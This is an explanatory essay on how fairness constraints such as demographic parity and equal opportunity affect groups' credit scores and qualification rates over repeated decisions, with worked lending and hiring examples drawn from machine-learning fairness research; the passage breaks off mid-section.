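# Why the same fairness constraint can help or harm a group in the long run

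## Fairness constraints, repeated decisions and what counts as help or harm

Banks, employers and colleges often decide about people by comparing a score with a cut-off. When average scores differ between social groups, such as men and women or two ethnic groups, a single cut-off accepts one group more often than the other. A fairness constraint requires a chosen statistic of the decisions, such as the acceptance rate, to be equal across groups. Most machine learning research on these constraints has looked at one batch of decisions about a fixed population. Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024) call this approach static fairness in *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*. But a loan or a job changes the person who gets it, and many of the same people, or others like them, will apply again.

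*How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2020) proves that the same fairness constraint can narrow the gap between two groups in some populations and widen it in others. In a hypothetical example, a law requires a lender with branches in two towns to approve two groups at equal rates. In both towns, 70% of group A, the advantaged group, would repay a loan, compared with 50% of group B, the disadvantaged one. Ten years later, group A's rate is still 70% in both towns, but group B's has risen to 62% in one and fallen to 42% in the other. The gap, which was 20 percentage points in both towns, is now 8 in the first and 28 in the second.

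### Two criteria applied to one set of applicants

A score is a single number that summarises how likely an applicant is to succeed, such as by repaying a loan or finishing a degree. The success probability, ρ, is the chance that an accepted person with a given score succeeds. People who would succeed are called qualified, and a group's qualification rate, α, is the share of its members who are qualified. The lender sees applicants' scores but not whether they are qualified.

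Here is a made-up pool of 200 applicants from each group, with the number of qualified people in brackets. Applicants with the same score are equally likely to succeed, whichever group they belong to.

| Score | Success probability (ρ) | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 90% | 80 (72) | 20 (18) |
| 600 | 80% | 60 (48) | 40 (32) |
| 500 | 50% | 40 (20) | 80 (40) |
| 400 | 20% | 20 (4) | 60 (12) |
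| All | | 200 (144) | 200 (102) |

The qualification rates are therefore 72% and 51%. Say the lender earns 2 units on each repaid loan and loses 3 on each default. A loan to someone with success probability ρ then brings in 2ρ − 3(1 − ρ) on average, so the lender breaks even at ρ = 0.6. In general, for a gain of u₊ and a loss of u₋, the break-even point is u₋/(u₊ + u₋). Under the unconstrained policy, the lender accepts everyone above the break-even point and nobody below it, which here means accepting scores of 600 and 700 in both groups.

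It is also a threshold policy, which accepts every applicant at or above some score. As long as a higher score always means a better chance of being qualified, no other kind of rule earns the lender more, and Zhang and colleagues show that this remains true under the common fairness constraints. But under these constraints the threshold may have to differ by group. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, acknowledge that separate thresholds may face legal challenges but consider them generally inevitable for some fairness criteria.

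Demographic parity requires both groups to have the same acceptance rate, written q. The unconstrained policy violates it, accepting 140 of 200 people in group A (70%) and 60 of 200 in group B (30%). *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced an alternative, equal opportunity, which requires the same acceptance rate only among people who would repay. The unconstrained policy violates this too, accepting 120 of the 144 people who would repay in group A (83%) and 50 of the 102 in group B (49%).

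In this pool, the cheapest way for the lender to reach demographic parity is to leave group A's threshold at 600 and lower group B's to 500. Equal opportunity requires slightly fewer extra loans, so the lender can randomly choose 70 of the 80 group B applicants with a score of 500. On average, 35 of those 70 are qualified.

| Policy | Acceptance rate, A | Acceptance rate, B | Qualified people accepted, A | Qualified people accepted, B | Lender's gain |
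|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 70% | 30% | 83% | 49% | 250 |
| Demographic parity | 70% | 70% | 83% | 88% | 210 |
| Equal opportunity | 70% | 65% | 83% | 83% | 215 |

Hardt and colleagues raised two objections to demographic parity. First, it only requires equal acceptance rates, so a lender could choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other and still comply. Second, a lender with perfect foresight, who accepted exactly the people who would repay, would violate demographic parity by accepting 72% of group A and 51% of group B. The same lender would satisfy equal opportunity.

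Schwöbel and Remmers (2022), in *The Long Arc of Fairness*, do not accept that perfect foresight settles the matter. They point out that wealth makes a loan easier to repay, so a lender who lends only to the wealthy can be highly accurate while people from poorer families never get loans they might have used to start a business. Demographic parity would break that pattern, but Schwöbel and Remmers grant that it would also leave some of these borrowers with debts they cannot repay, making them worse off than if they had been refused. The static table cannot settle the disagreement because both sides are making claims about what happens after the decision.

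### From one decision to the next

In the lending model of Liu and colleagues, a borrower who repays earns the bank a profit and gains a higher credit score, while a default costs the bank money and lowers the borrower's score. Under demographic parity in the example above, 80 more people in group B receive loans than under the unconstrained policy. About 40 of them end up with higher scores and about 40 with lower ones. This creates a feedback loop, because the lender next applies its rule to a group B with different scores, and its decisions change those scores again.

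A decision can affect the qualifications of people other than those it was made about. Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2018), in *From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality*, note that a college's policy affects the qualifications of next year's applicants, not those of the students it has just admitted. They also distinguish real changes in people's qualifications from changes in who applies, which look the same to the admissions office. A policy can also affect people before they apply, because the standard they expect to face can change their incentive to invest in skills, as Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury argued in the 1990s.

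In another kind of feedback loop, the decision mainly changes the records. Gohar and colleagues cite predictive policing, where extra patrols in a district lead to more reported incidents there, which then justify more patrols. In lending, hiring and admissions, the main concern is how decisions change people's actual prospects.

Models of the loop usually assume a myopic policy, in which the decision-maker does what is best for the current round and ignores the effect on later ones. Mouzannar and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that institutions are rarely, if ever, aware of the dynamics. A myopic lender under a fairness constraint picks the most profitable thresholds that satisfy the constraint in the current round, and in most of these models it recalculates them each round as the population shifts. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*,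 instead keep the thresholds fixed after launch and examine how they perform on the population that results from them.

If the loop runs long enough, it may reach an equilibrium, where qualification rates no longer change from round to round. Suppose that in each round 90% of a group's qualified members stay qualified and 20% of its unqualified members become qualified. If 30% of the group is qualified at first, the next rate is 0.9 × 30% + 0.2 × 70% = 41%. The rate then rises to 49% and 54%, in ever smaller steps towards two thirds. At two thirds, the number of people who lapse (10% of the qualified) equals the number who improve (20% of the unqualified), so the rate stays constant even though individuals still gain and lose qualifications. If only 80% of the qualified stayed qualified, the group would settle at one half. A fairness constraint can shift the equilibrium because it changes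 who gets accepted, and acceptance can change both how likely qualified people are to stay qualified and how likely unqualified people are to become qualified.

Zhang and colleagues prove that at least one equilibrium exists under fairly general conditions, but in some of their simulations the rates swing back and forth and never settle. There may also be several equilibria. Mouzannar and colleagues show that, when there are, two groups that respond to decisions in exactly the same way can end up at permanently different levels only because they started at different levels.

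"Long run" also means different things in different papers. Liu and colleagues deliberately stop after one round, reasoning that institutions redesign their systems from time to time and that over longer periods the wider economy may matter more than the lender's choices. This is a good reason to be cautious about equilibria, which can take many rounds to reach. But a result about one round tells us little about where repeated rounds would lead.

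### Four yardsticks

Whether a constraint has helped depends on what one measures. Four quantities come up again and again in the literature:

- the gap between the groups' qualification rates (or average scores);
- the level of the disadvantaged group;
- the level of both groups;
- the decision-maker's gain.

The gap between two groups can shrink while both become worse off, or grow while both become better off. Suppose that 70% of group A and 50% of group B can repay a loan at first, and that after some years under a constraint the shares are 45% and 40%. The gap has shrunk from 20 points to 5, so a regulator who tracked only the gap would call this a success, although a smaller share of each group can now repay. If the shares had instead risen to 85% and 60%, both groups would be better off, but the gap would have grown to 25 points. If they had ended at 60% and 58%, the gap would be only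 2 points and group B would be better off, but at group A's expense.

Moral philosophers call closing a gap by making people worse off "levelling down". In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that it is common in machine learning because the field measures fairness almost entirely as a difference between groups. They address static problems, such as a cancer test made less sensitive for one group just to match another group's error rate, and they object most to losses that don't help the disadvantaged group. The objection seems to apply with some force to repeated decisions, because people made worse off there lose their later ability to qualify for anything.

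Dropping the gap as a yardstick would be a mistake, however. If the groups become equally qualified, and scores mean the same thing in both, an unconstrained lender will accept them at equal rates anyway and the constraint can be lifted. If the gap remains, the constraint has to remain too. Schwöbel and Remmers make the same point about quotas for women on company boards, arguing that a quota has not achieved its purpose if a board meets it at every appointment but the pool of qualified candidates never changes. They recommend stating the ethical goal separately from the formula, before choosing a formula.

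Valdrighi and colleagues make a similar separation in their mathematics. They distinguish an egalitarian measure, the difference between two groups' burdens from rejections, from a Rawlsian one (after the philosopher John Rawls), the burden on the worse-off group. They track the decision-maker's loss separately from both, and that loss doesn't necessarily track anyone's welfare. Suppose the lender's loss counts every mistake, including each refusal of a person who would have repaid. Rejecting someone with a 50% chance of repaying then adds half a mistake on average. If an earlier default has cut that chance to 10%, rejecting the same person adds only a tenth of a mistake, so the lender's loss is lower because the applicant's prospects are worse.

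Fairness can also serve the decision-maker's interest. Valdrighi and colleagues identify conditions under which a policy that gives more weight to fairness appears worse for the decision-maker on data available before launch, but proves better once each policy has changed the population it applies to. Mouzannar and colleagues found cases in which demographic parity raises the institution's total gain over time, and others in which the groups become equally qualified, but at a lower level.

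All of these measures need a baseline. If group B rises from 50% to 55% under a constraint but would have reached 60% without one, the group has improved, but the constraint has held it back. Liu and colleagues use "active harm" for a fall in the group's average score and "relative harm" for a result worse than the unconstrained policy would have given.

### From affirmative action to machine learning

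*Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010), a survey of the field, traces economists' work on a version of this problem to two papers from the early 1970s. Edmund Phelps took some difference between groups as given and asked how employers with imperfect information would react to it. Kenneth Arrow showed that groups that start out identical can become unequal, because employers' low expectations of one group can be self-fulfilling. In 1977 Loury added a dynamic argument, summarised in *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* (2020), that differences between groups may persist even if decision-makers stop discriminating, so affirmative action may be necessary to correct them.

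The modern version of this question began with Coate and Loury (1993), *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*. They modelled affirmative action as a government order that employers assign workers from each group to the better jobs at the same rate, which is equivalent to demographic parity, and asked whether the gains could outlast the policy. They found that in some circumstances the order eliminates employers' negative beliefs about a group, but in others, which they considered equally plausible, the beliefs persist or get worse, and are correct. After seventeen more years of theory, Fang and Moro reported that the models typically still allow lasting inequality even when employers meet the quota.

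Computer scientists began studying the problem seriously in 2018. Lily Hu and Yiling Chen studied demographic parity in a labour market with a temporary and a permanent stage, using a model similar to the economists'. Liu and colleagues compared demographic parity with equal opportunity on real credit scores. Mouzannar and colleagues replaced the detailed account of workers and employers with a general model of how acceptance rates change qualifications, which could apply to a college as well as a firm. Their model assumes that both groups respond to decisions identically and that the institution can see who is qualified. Zhang and colleagues dropped both assumptions and found that, in this more general setting, the same constraint could have opposite effects. Their lending experiments used real credit data but simulated how borrowers changed from one round to the next.

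## One round of decisions: when extra acceptances raise or lower a group's scores

Lending more to a group can raise or lower its average score, depending on how many of the new borrowers repay. Liu and colleagues worked out which to expect after one round of lending. In their model, each repayment or default changes a borrower's score by a set number of points, and people the bank turns away keep the same score on average.

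### The outcome curve

In their simulations, repayment adds 75 points and default removes 150. For someone with success probability ρ, the average effect of a loan is therefore

75ρ − 150(1 − ρ) = 225ρ − 150 points,

which is positive only if ρ is above 2/3. A borrower with a 60% chance of repaying will probably repay, but still loses 15 points on average, because a default costs twice as many points as a repayment earns.

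The bank has a break-even point of its own. Suppose it earns 1 unit on each repaid loan and loses 4 on each default, so that it breaks even at ρ = 0.8. Here is a made-up group B of 100 people:

| Success probability (ρ) | People | Average change in score from a loan | Bank's average gain from a loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | +52.5 | +0.5 |
| 0.75 | 20 | +18.75 | −0.25 |
| 0.4 | 50 | −60 | −2 |

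The unconstrained bank lends only to the 30 people with ρ = 0.9. It refuses the 20 people with ρ = 0.75, even though a loan would raise their scores on average, because it would lose money on them. If a rule made the bank lend to more of the group, it would work down the list from the highest score:

| People accepted | Change in the group's mean score |
|---|---|
| 30 | +15.75 |
| 50 | +19.5 |
| 70 | +7.5 |
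| 90 | −4.5 |

The mean covers all 100 people, including those who get no loan. The first 30 loans add 30 × 52.5 = 1,575 points, or 15.75 per person. The next 20 add a little to that total. Every loan after that goes to someone who will probably default.

Liu and colleagues call the graph of the mean change against the acceptance rate the outcome curve. Its slope at any point is the average effect of a loan on the next person in line. Because the bank takes the highest scores first, the slope never increases as the acceptance rate rises, which makes the curve concave. In this group, the curve peaks at an acceptance rate of 50% and falls below zero at 82.5%. If π(x) is the share of the group with score x, τ(x) the fraction of those people the bank accepts and Δ(x) the average effect of a loan on them, the height of the curve is the sum of π(x)τ(x)Δ(x) over all scores.

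The two kinds of harm defined by Liu and colleagues correspond to ranges of acceptance rates on this curve. Active harm, where the group's mean score falls, begins at 82.5%. Relative harm, where the group does worse than it would under the unconstrained policy, begins at 56.25%. The unconstrained bank accepts 30% of the group, which raises its mean by 15.75 points, and at 56.25% the gain has fallen back to that level. A constraint that moves the acceptance rate to between 30% and 56.25% therefore helps group B. Between 56.25% and 82.5%, the group's mean still rises, but by less than it would have without the constraint.

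The unconstrained policy can't cause active harm in this model because Liu and colleagues assume that a loan is profitable for the bank only if it also raises the borrower's score on average. They defend this by pointing out that a bank loses the amount it lent when a borrower defaults but earns only the interest when the borrower repays. The assumption seems reasonable for an ordinary bank, but it would fail for a lender that charged enough interest to break even at ρ = 0.6, for example. That lender would make money on borrowers between 0.6 and 2/3 while lowering their scores on average.

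The same curve can describe decisions other than loans. Liu and colleagues give the example of an advertising agency that shows adverts for courses or jobs to the people most likely to respond. Someone who isn't interested may become even less interested after seeing the advert, and a group with lower average interest sees fewer adverts. They mention a related case, the marketing of computers to men in the 1980s, which arguably contributed to the gender gap in computing. They also discuss college admissions, but doubt that one number can capture enough about a student.

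### Why the size of the group matters

Suppose that 90 of every 100 people in group A have ρ = 0.9 and the other 10 have ρ = 0.4. Without a constraint, the bank accepts 90% of group A and 30% of group B. Under demographic parity, it has to accept both groups at the same rate, and the rate it chooses depends on how many applicants each group supplies.

Suppose the bank accepts 50% of each group and considers raising both rates together. Each extra loan earns it an average of 0.5 units in group A and loses it 2 in group B. If group A has more than four times as many applicants as group B, the gains outweigh the losses, and the bank raises the rates to 90%. At that point, it has lowered group B's mean score by 4.5 points. The bank makes the unprofitable loans to group B because lowering the rates would mean turning away profitable applicants in group A.

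If group B is larger, the bank stops at 50%, which happens to be the best possible rate for group B. If group B makes up more than two thirds of applicants, the bank lends to only 30% of each group, and group B gets exactly what it would have got without the constraint. The general rule is that the bank raises the common acceptance rate q for as long as

g_A × u_A(q) + g_B × u_B(q) > 0,

where g_A and g_B are the groups' shares of the applicants, and u_A(q) and u_B(q) are the bank's average gains on the next person in line in each group.

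Liu and colleagues prove that this kind of overshoot is a general danger. If accepting group B at group A's unconstrained rate would lower group B's mean score, demographic parity causes active harm whenever group B is a small enough share of the population. They also prove that, under fairly mild conditions, there is a range of group sizes for which demographic parity does better for group B than the unconstrained policy. The small-group case matters because fairness rules often protect minorities.

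Equal opportunity can overshoot too. The table below shows the effect of both constraints on the same two groups when only group B's share of the applicants changes.

| Group B's share of applicants | Demographic parity: group B's acceptance rate | Change in group B's mean score | Equal opportunity: group B's acceptance rate | Change in group B's mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | −4.5 | 93% | −6.1 |
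| 15% | 90% | −4.5 | 50% | +19.5 |
| 30% | 50% | +19.5 | 50% | +19.5 |
| 80% | 30% | +15.75 | 30% | +15.75 |

At 15%, equal opportunity gives group B the best available outcome, while demographic parity harms it. This is because equal opportunity counts only acceptances of people who would repay. Once the bank has run out of good risks in group B, only 40% of the additional people it accepts there are qualified, so it would have to make many bad loans to raise the group's figure a little. Lending less to group A is cheaper. At 10%, however, group A's business is worth so much to the bank that it makes the bad loans anyway, and slightly more of them than demographic parity would require.

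### When equal opportunity accepts fewer people

If a bank with no fairness constraint would accept group B at a lower rate than the other group, adding demographic parity never reduces its lending to group B, but adding equal opportunity can. Liu and colleagues call the equal opportunity result surprising and trace it to high inequality within the disadvantaged group.

Now suppose the groups are equal in size. Of every 100 people in group A, 60 have ρ = 0.9 and 40 have ρ = 0.75. Of every 100 in group B, 40 have ρ = 0.9 and 60 have ρ = 0.1. With the same break-even point of 0.8, the unconstrained bank accepts 60% of group A and 40% of group B. But it rejects everyone in group A with ρ = 0.75, and 30 of those 40 people would have repaid. It therefore accepts 54 of the 84 qualified people in group A (64%), compared with 36 of the 42 in group B (86%).

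The bank is therefore treating group A unfairly by the standard of equal opportunity, even though group A has better scores and gets more loans. The bank can comply by making 24 more loans in group A, which would cost it 6 units, or by refusing 10 good borrowers in group B, which would cost it 5. It chooses the second option. Group B's acceptance rate drops from 40% to 30%, and its mean score rises by 15.75 points instead of 21. Under demographic parity, group B would have kept its 40 loans.

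Liu and colleagues conclude that no general rule determines which of the two criteria gives the better outcome. But they find that equal opportunity is safer in a special case where group B's scores have the same distribution as the other group's but shifted downwards, the success probability rises linearly with the score, and accepting everyone above group B's average would raise the group's mean. Equal opportunity then improves group B's scores whenever demographic parity does, and for some group sizes it improves them when demographic parity causes active harm. Real groups may also differ in the spread of their scores, so a regulator would need to see both full distributions before relying on this result.

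### The simulation on credit scores from 2003

Liu and colleagues tested the model on a sample of 301,536 TransUnion TransRisk scores from 2003, which range from 300 to 850. They compared white non-Hispanic borrowers, who made up 82% of their simulated population, with Black borrowers, who made up 18%. The data included the distribution of scores in each group and the share of people at each score who later defaulted. A person counted as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on at least one account over the following 18 to 24 months. Default rates at a given score differed by race, so they used a separate success probability for each group.

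They then ran the simulation with two kinds of bank. When a default cost the bank 4 times as much as a repaid loan earned it, demographic parity led it to lend so much to Black borrowers that their average score fell. Equal opportunity and the unconstrained policy avoided this and had similar effects on the group's average score. When a default cost the bank 10 times as much, none of the policies caused active harm.

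The second bank is more cautious, with a break-even point of about 0.91 instead of 0.8. It refuses many people with success probabilities between 2/3 and 0.91, whom a loan would help on average. If a fairness constraint pushes this bank to lend more, it can accept more of these people than the first bank could before it reaches anyone likely to be harmed. A constraint can therefore add more helpful loans when the bank's own policy is much stricter than is good for borrowers. The same is true when a bank underestimates group B's scores.

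The simulation uses real score distributions and default rates, but the gain of 75 points, the loss of 150 and the two cost ratios are assumptions. The measure of default is also fairly loose, since it covers all of a person's accounts and not just a new loan. Someone who missed payments on an old credit card might still have repaid the new loan, or the new loan might have caused them to miss payments elsewhere. I read the simulation as showing that active harm can occur with realistic score distributions, not as an estimate of how often it does.

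### What changes if rejection does harm

The model's results depend heavily on the assumption that rejection doesn't lower an applicant's score. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that applying for credit and being refused may lower a real score slightly, but they consider the effect small compared with that of a default. They also argue that the model partly accounts for wrongful rejections. If the bank turns down more applicants who would have repaid in one group than in the other, that group misses out on the points those applicants would have earned, and the gap between the groups grows.

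Rejection may do more damage if the score stands for a person's wider prospects. Valdrighi and colleagues give a medical example in which a patient who doesn't get treatment deteriorates, while a treatment that fails leaves the patient no worse than before. No one in such a group is harmed by being accepted, so the outcome curve never turns down and a constraint can't overshoot. In most of their lending simulations, they assume that a rejection costs 50 points. Applying that figure to the first group B above changes the picture a good deal:

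| People accepted | Mean change if rejection is harmless | Mean change if rejection costs 50 points |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | +15.75 | −19.25 |
| 50 | +19.5 | −5.5 |
| 70 | +7.5 | −7.5 |
| 90 | −4.5 | −9.5 |

Accepting 50 people is still best, but the unconstrained policy, which accepts 30, is now the worst of the four. Even the 90% acceptance rate, which caused both active and relative harm before, now causes less damage. A person with ρ = 0.4 loses 60 points on average from a loan and 50 from a refusal, so lending to them is only 10 points worse than refusing them. Refusing people with ρ = 0.75 makes a much larger difference.

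Liu and colleagues explain how to add the effect of rejection to their model. They say that all their results hold as long as the benefit of acceptance over rejection grows with the score and the unconstrained policy doesn't lower the group's mean. Here the unconstrained policy does lower the mean, so whether demographic parity hurts group B can depend on the effect of rejection, which the original simulation sets to zero. Assuming that a rejection lowers the score by a third as much as a default is probably too harsh for a credit score in the narrow sense, but it may be more plausible for a small business that closes because it couldn't borrow.

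### Maximising the improvement within a profit budget

If the aim is to raise group B's scores, the bank could pursue it directly. Liu and colleagues propose choosing the policy that raises group B's mean score the most without reducing the bank's profit by more than a fixed amount. The bank lends to group B applicants in descending order of score until it reaches the peak of the outcome curve or its profit has fallen by that amount, whichever comes first.

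In the first example, where rejection is harmless, the unconstrained bank earns 15 units on every 100 people in group B. A budget of 5 units pays for loans to all 20 people with ρ = 0.75 and brings the group to the peak, a gain of 19.5 points. A budget of 2.5 pays for loans to 10 of them, for a gain of about 17.6. A budget of 50 would fund only 20 extra loans, because further lending would lower the group's mean. Demographic parity at an acceptance rate of 90% costs the bank 85 units on the same 100 people and leaves them worse off.

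This rule doesn't refer to group A, so a large group A can't make it overshoot. But the bank must know how a loan affects people at each score, and Liu and colleagues say the rule's value as a basis for regulation depends on how accurate that knowledge is. A fairness constraint such as demographic parity is less demanding, because a regulator can check it just by counting acceptances.

Another concern is the goal itself, which leaves the acceptance rates at 90% and 50%. That will not satisfy anyone who thinks access to credit matters for its own sake. The goal is also only about the group's mean score. Of the 20 additional borrowers, about 15 repay and gain 75 points each, while about 5 default and lose 150 each, so those 5 would have been better off if refused. Liu and colleagues leave individual outcomes and the spread of scores within a group to future work.

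### Judging a policy on the population it creates

So far, helping group B has always cost the bank something. Valdrighi and colleagues identified cases where a fairer policy is also better for the lender, because of how each policy changes the applicants.

They consider a lender that can give more or less priority to fairness. It chooses its thresholds to minimise

(1 − λ) × the lender's loss + λ × unfairness,

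where the fairness weight λ lies between 0 and 1. A weight of 0 gives the unconstrained policy. On the data available before launch, a higher weight never reduces the lender's loss and never increases unfairness, so there seems to be a plain trade-off. Valdrighi and colleagues then let each policy make one round of decisions, update everyone's score, and apply the same thresholds to the new scores. They call a weight dominated if another weight now does at least as well on both measures and better on one of them. Nobody has a reason to prefer a dominated weight, at least by those two measures.

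Their main theorem gives a condition under which a larger weight dominates all sufficiently small weights, including zero. The condition holds when a member of group B who is exactly at the lender's break-even point ends up, on average, in a state that costs the lender less if accepted than if rejected.

The bank from the earlier examples shows why this is enough. Suppose an applicant has ρ = 0.8, and repaying one loan would raise that to 0.85. On average, the bank breaks even on the first loan. But 80% of such borrowers repay, and the next loan to each of them is worth 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 4 = 0.25 units. The other 20% default, and the bank can refuse them next time at no cost. Accepting the applicant is therefore worth 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 units in the next round, while rejecting them is worth nothing. Accepting an applicant just below the break-even point costs the bank very little today and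 offers almost the same future gain.

The same reasoning applies to any lender that counts only the results of its own loans, provided that repaying one loan makes people more likely to repay the next. It still holds when some borrowers default, because the lender can stop lending to them, although those borrowers are left with lower scores.

The result depends on how the lender defines fairness. If it tries to reduce the burden on the worst-off group, it never raises either group's threshold. If it tries to equalise the two groups' burdens, it may also raise group A's threshold and so lose customers there who would have become more profitable. In that case, the fairer policy wins only if the lender gains more from group B than it loses from group A, and group B does not end up with the lower burden.

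These extra conditions can fail in practice. Valdrighi and colleagues used the same 2003 credit data, with a population that was 88% white and 12% Black. They assumed that the lender gains 1 unit from a repaid loan and loses 5 from a default, and that scores rise by 75 after a repayment and fall by 150 after a default and by 50 after a rejection. When the lender aimed to help the worst-off group, the threshold for white applicants stayed at about 600, and giving some weight to fairness reduced the lender's later loss. When it aimed to equalise the groups, the threshold for white applicants rose to 700 at a fairness weight of around 0.4. The lost business among the white majority outweighed the gains among Black applicants, and the lender did best when it gave fairness no weight.

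They then kept the aim of helping the worst-off group and varied how much a repayment raises a score. With no weight on fairness, the threshold for Black applicants was about 655.

| Points gained by repaying | Smallest undominated fairness weight | Threshold for Black applicants at that weight |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | about 0.09 | about 620 |
| 75 | about 0.19 | about 580 |
| 150 | about 0.27 | about 550 |

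The thresholds are easier to interpret than the weights, because the weights depend on how one scales the two losses. In the middle case, any threshold between roughly 580 and 655 that the lender might have chosen for Black applicants by this method was a mistake for both sides. The more a repaid loan improves a borrower's prospects, the further below its usual level the lender should have set the threshold.

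However, a group can count as better off in these simulations while its average score falls, because Valdrighi and colleagues measure the burden on a group by how many of its members the lender rejects. They note that slightly lowering the threshold raises the newly accepted people's scores from their starting point if the lender's break-even point is above the borrowers' own, as Liu and colleagues assumed for banks. That condition doesn't guarantee that lowering the threshold by 75 or 100 points is good for the group.

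The lender's side of the comparison is also incomplete, because it counts the loss on the changed population but not on the first round of loans. This makes little difference near the break-even point, where the first loan costs almost nothing, but it could matter for the larger drops in the table. A lender that counted both rounds would still want to go somewhat below its usual threshold, but perhaps not as far as 550.

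The theorem also covers lenders that measure their loss by accuracy, which can improve simply because borrowers have become less likely to repay. Valdrighi and colleagues demonstrate this with an extreme case in which repayments and rejections leave scores unchanged and defaults lower them by 150 points, so lending can only lower scores. As the weight on fairness rose, Black applicants became less qualified on average. The lender's accuracy still improved, because people who had defaulted were now easy to reject correctly, and small fairness weights were again dominated. When the loss counted only the loans actually made, it did not improve in this way.

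A fairness measure can go wrong in a similar way. Equal opportunity, for example, counts only rejected people who would have repaid. If rejection hurts people's prospects more than a default would, a stricter lender can appear fairer over time because the people it rejects become unqualified and drop out of the count. An institution that reports progress on accuracy or equal opportunity should therefore also report how qualification rates have changed.

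### What happens when the rounds repeat

Both models stop after one update of the scores. In *Fairness Is Not Static* (2020), Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google extended Liu and colleagues' lending model to many rounds, using software that simulates a bank, its applicants and their changing scores. *ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) compares a bank that maximises its immediate profit with one that does the same but must also satisfy equal opportunity.

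The equal opportunity bank sometimes used a lower threshold for group B and lent too much to it. Group B's average credit score fell further behind group A's than under the profit-maximising bank, but group B received significantly more loans in total. Srinivasan points out that the constraint could be good or bad for group B, depending on whether loans or credit scores better measure its welfare. A loan that someone fails to repay may still have paid for a car repair or a month's rent, which the score doesn't record. But a falling score makes the next loan harder to get, so the extra access may not last.

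Later studies have reused this simulation to test other methods. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (2024) also warns that a policy can satisfy a fairness constraint at every step and still widen the credit gap in the long run. Because these studies use variations of one simple model, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had used independent data on borrowers.

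Such data is hard to get. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) explains that the usual credit datasets are snapshots taken under one fixed acceptance rule, with no repeated applications, so they can't show how people respond when the rule changes. An experiment would subject a protected group to rules that are expected to fail, which would be unethical and conflict with fair-lending regulations. Even a lender with years of records doesn't know whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), this missing information left some algorithms designed to be fair unable to correct unfairness in the population as a whole.

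Equal opportunity also becomes ambiguous when decisions are repeated. D'Amour and colleagues found that a bank can accept the same share of qualified people from both groups in every round and still accept different shares over the whole period. This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in each part of the data disappears when the parts are combined. Suppose a bank accepts 50% of qualified applicants from each group in a bad year and 90% in a good one. Group A has 100 qualified applicants in the bad year and 300 in the good year, while group B has 300 and then 100. Over the two years, the bank accepts 320 of the 400 qualified people in group A (80%) but only 240 of the 400 in group B (60%).

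## Equal acceptance by accepting more of one group or fewer of the other

Demographic parity requires two groups to have equal acceptance rates, but doesn't specify what the rate should be. An employer that accepts 60% of group A and 40% of group B can comply by accepting more of group B or fewer of group A. A bank that can't tell who will repay usually does some of both. Mouzannar and colleagues assume that the institution can see exactly who is qualified, which makes it easier to follow each route separately over many rounds.

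### Which route costs less

Without a constraint, this employer accepts every qualified person and nobody else, so each group's acceptance rate equals its qualification rate. Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B are qualified. To reach parity at 60%, the employer accepts all the qualified people in group B and a third of the unqualified ones (20 out of every 60). To reach parity at 40%, it accepts only two thirds of the qualified people in group A (40 out of every 60).

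Mouzannar and colleagues prove that the choice depends on the sign of

(A's share of applicants × gain from a qualified person) − (B's share × loss from an unqualified person).

The employer accepts more of group B if the result is positive and fewer of group A if it is negative. To see why, suppose the employer accepts 40% of both groups and considers raising both rates by one point. The extra people from group A are all qualified, and the extra people from group B are all unqualified. Each further point up to 60% has the same value, so the employer either raises both rates to 60% or keeps them at 40%.

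Here are the results for 1,000 applicants, with a gain of 1 and a loss of 2:

| Group A's share | Sign test | Profit without constraint | Profit if it accepts more of B | Profit if it accepts fewer of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.8 − 0.4 = +0.4 | 560 | 480 | 400 |
| 50% | 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5 | 500 | 300 | 400 |

The employer switches from accepting fewer of group A to accepting more of group B when group A's share of applicants rises above two thirds, which is also the employer's break-even point. In general, the employer accepts more of group B only if group A's share is above the break-even point, regardless of the size of the gap between the groups. An institution that loses a lot from each mistake will therefore tend to comply by turning away qualified people, unless group B is very small.

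The second route also violates equal opportunity, because the employer accepts all the qualified people in group B but only two thirds of those in group A. The first route satisfies both constraints.

A regulator might fine unequal acceptance instead of forbidding it. *Impact of Fairness Regulations on Institutions' Policies and Population Qualifications* (Montaseri and Gohari, 2024) proves that a fine changes the institution's behaviour only if it exceeds the lowest cost of narrowing the gap. When group A is 80% of the 1,000 applicants, the employer can narrow the gap by one percentage point by accepting 2 unqualified people from group B, which costs 4 units, or by refusing 8 qualified people from group A, which costs 8. The employer would therefore ignore a fine of 3 units per point but close the gap completely if the fine were 5.

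Montaseri and Gohari also allow more than two levels of qualification. The institution then starts with the changes that cost it least, perhaps accepting people in group B who only just fall short, and may later refuse marginal people in group A, so it can end up doing both. They also find that a fine proportional to the square of the gap can't guarantee full parity, because the fine for a very small gap is almost zero.

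### Groups that settle at different levels

In the model of Mouzannar and colleagues, a group's next qualification rate is

α × f₁ + (1 − α) × f₀,

where f₁ is the share of qualified people who stay qualified and f₀ is the share of unqualified people who become qualified. Both depend on how many qualified and how many unqualified members of the group the institution has just accepted. People respond to how the institution treats their group, not to their own result, which suits a case like college admissions, where the next applicants are different people.

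Now suppose that if the employer accepts more than half of a group, 85% of its qualified members stay qualified and 35% of the others become qualified. If the employer accepts less than half, the figures are 65% and 15%. (The model requires smooth responses, but a steep curve in place of this jump would lead to the same equilibria.) Without a constraint, the qualification rate then moves as follows:

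0% → 30% ← 50% → 70% ← 100%

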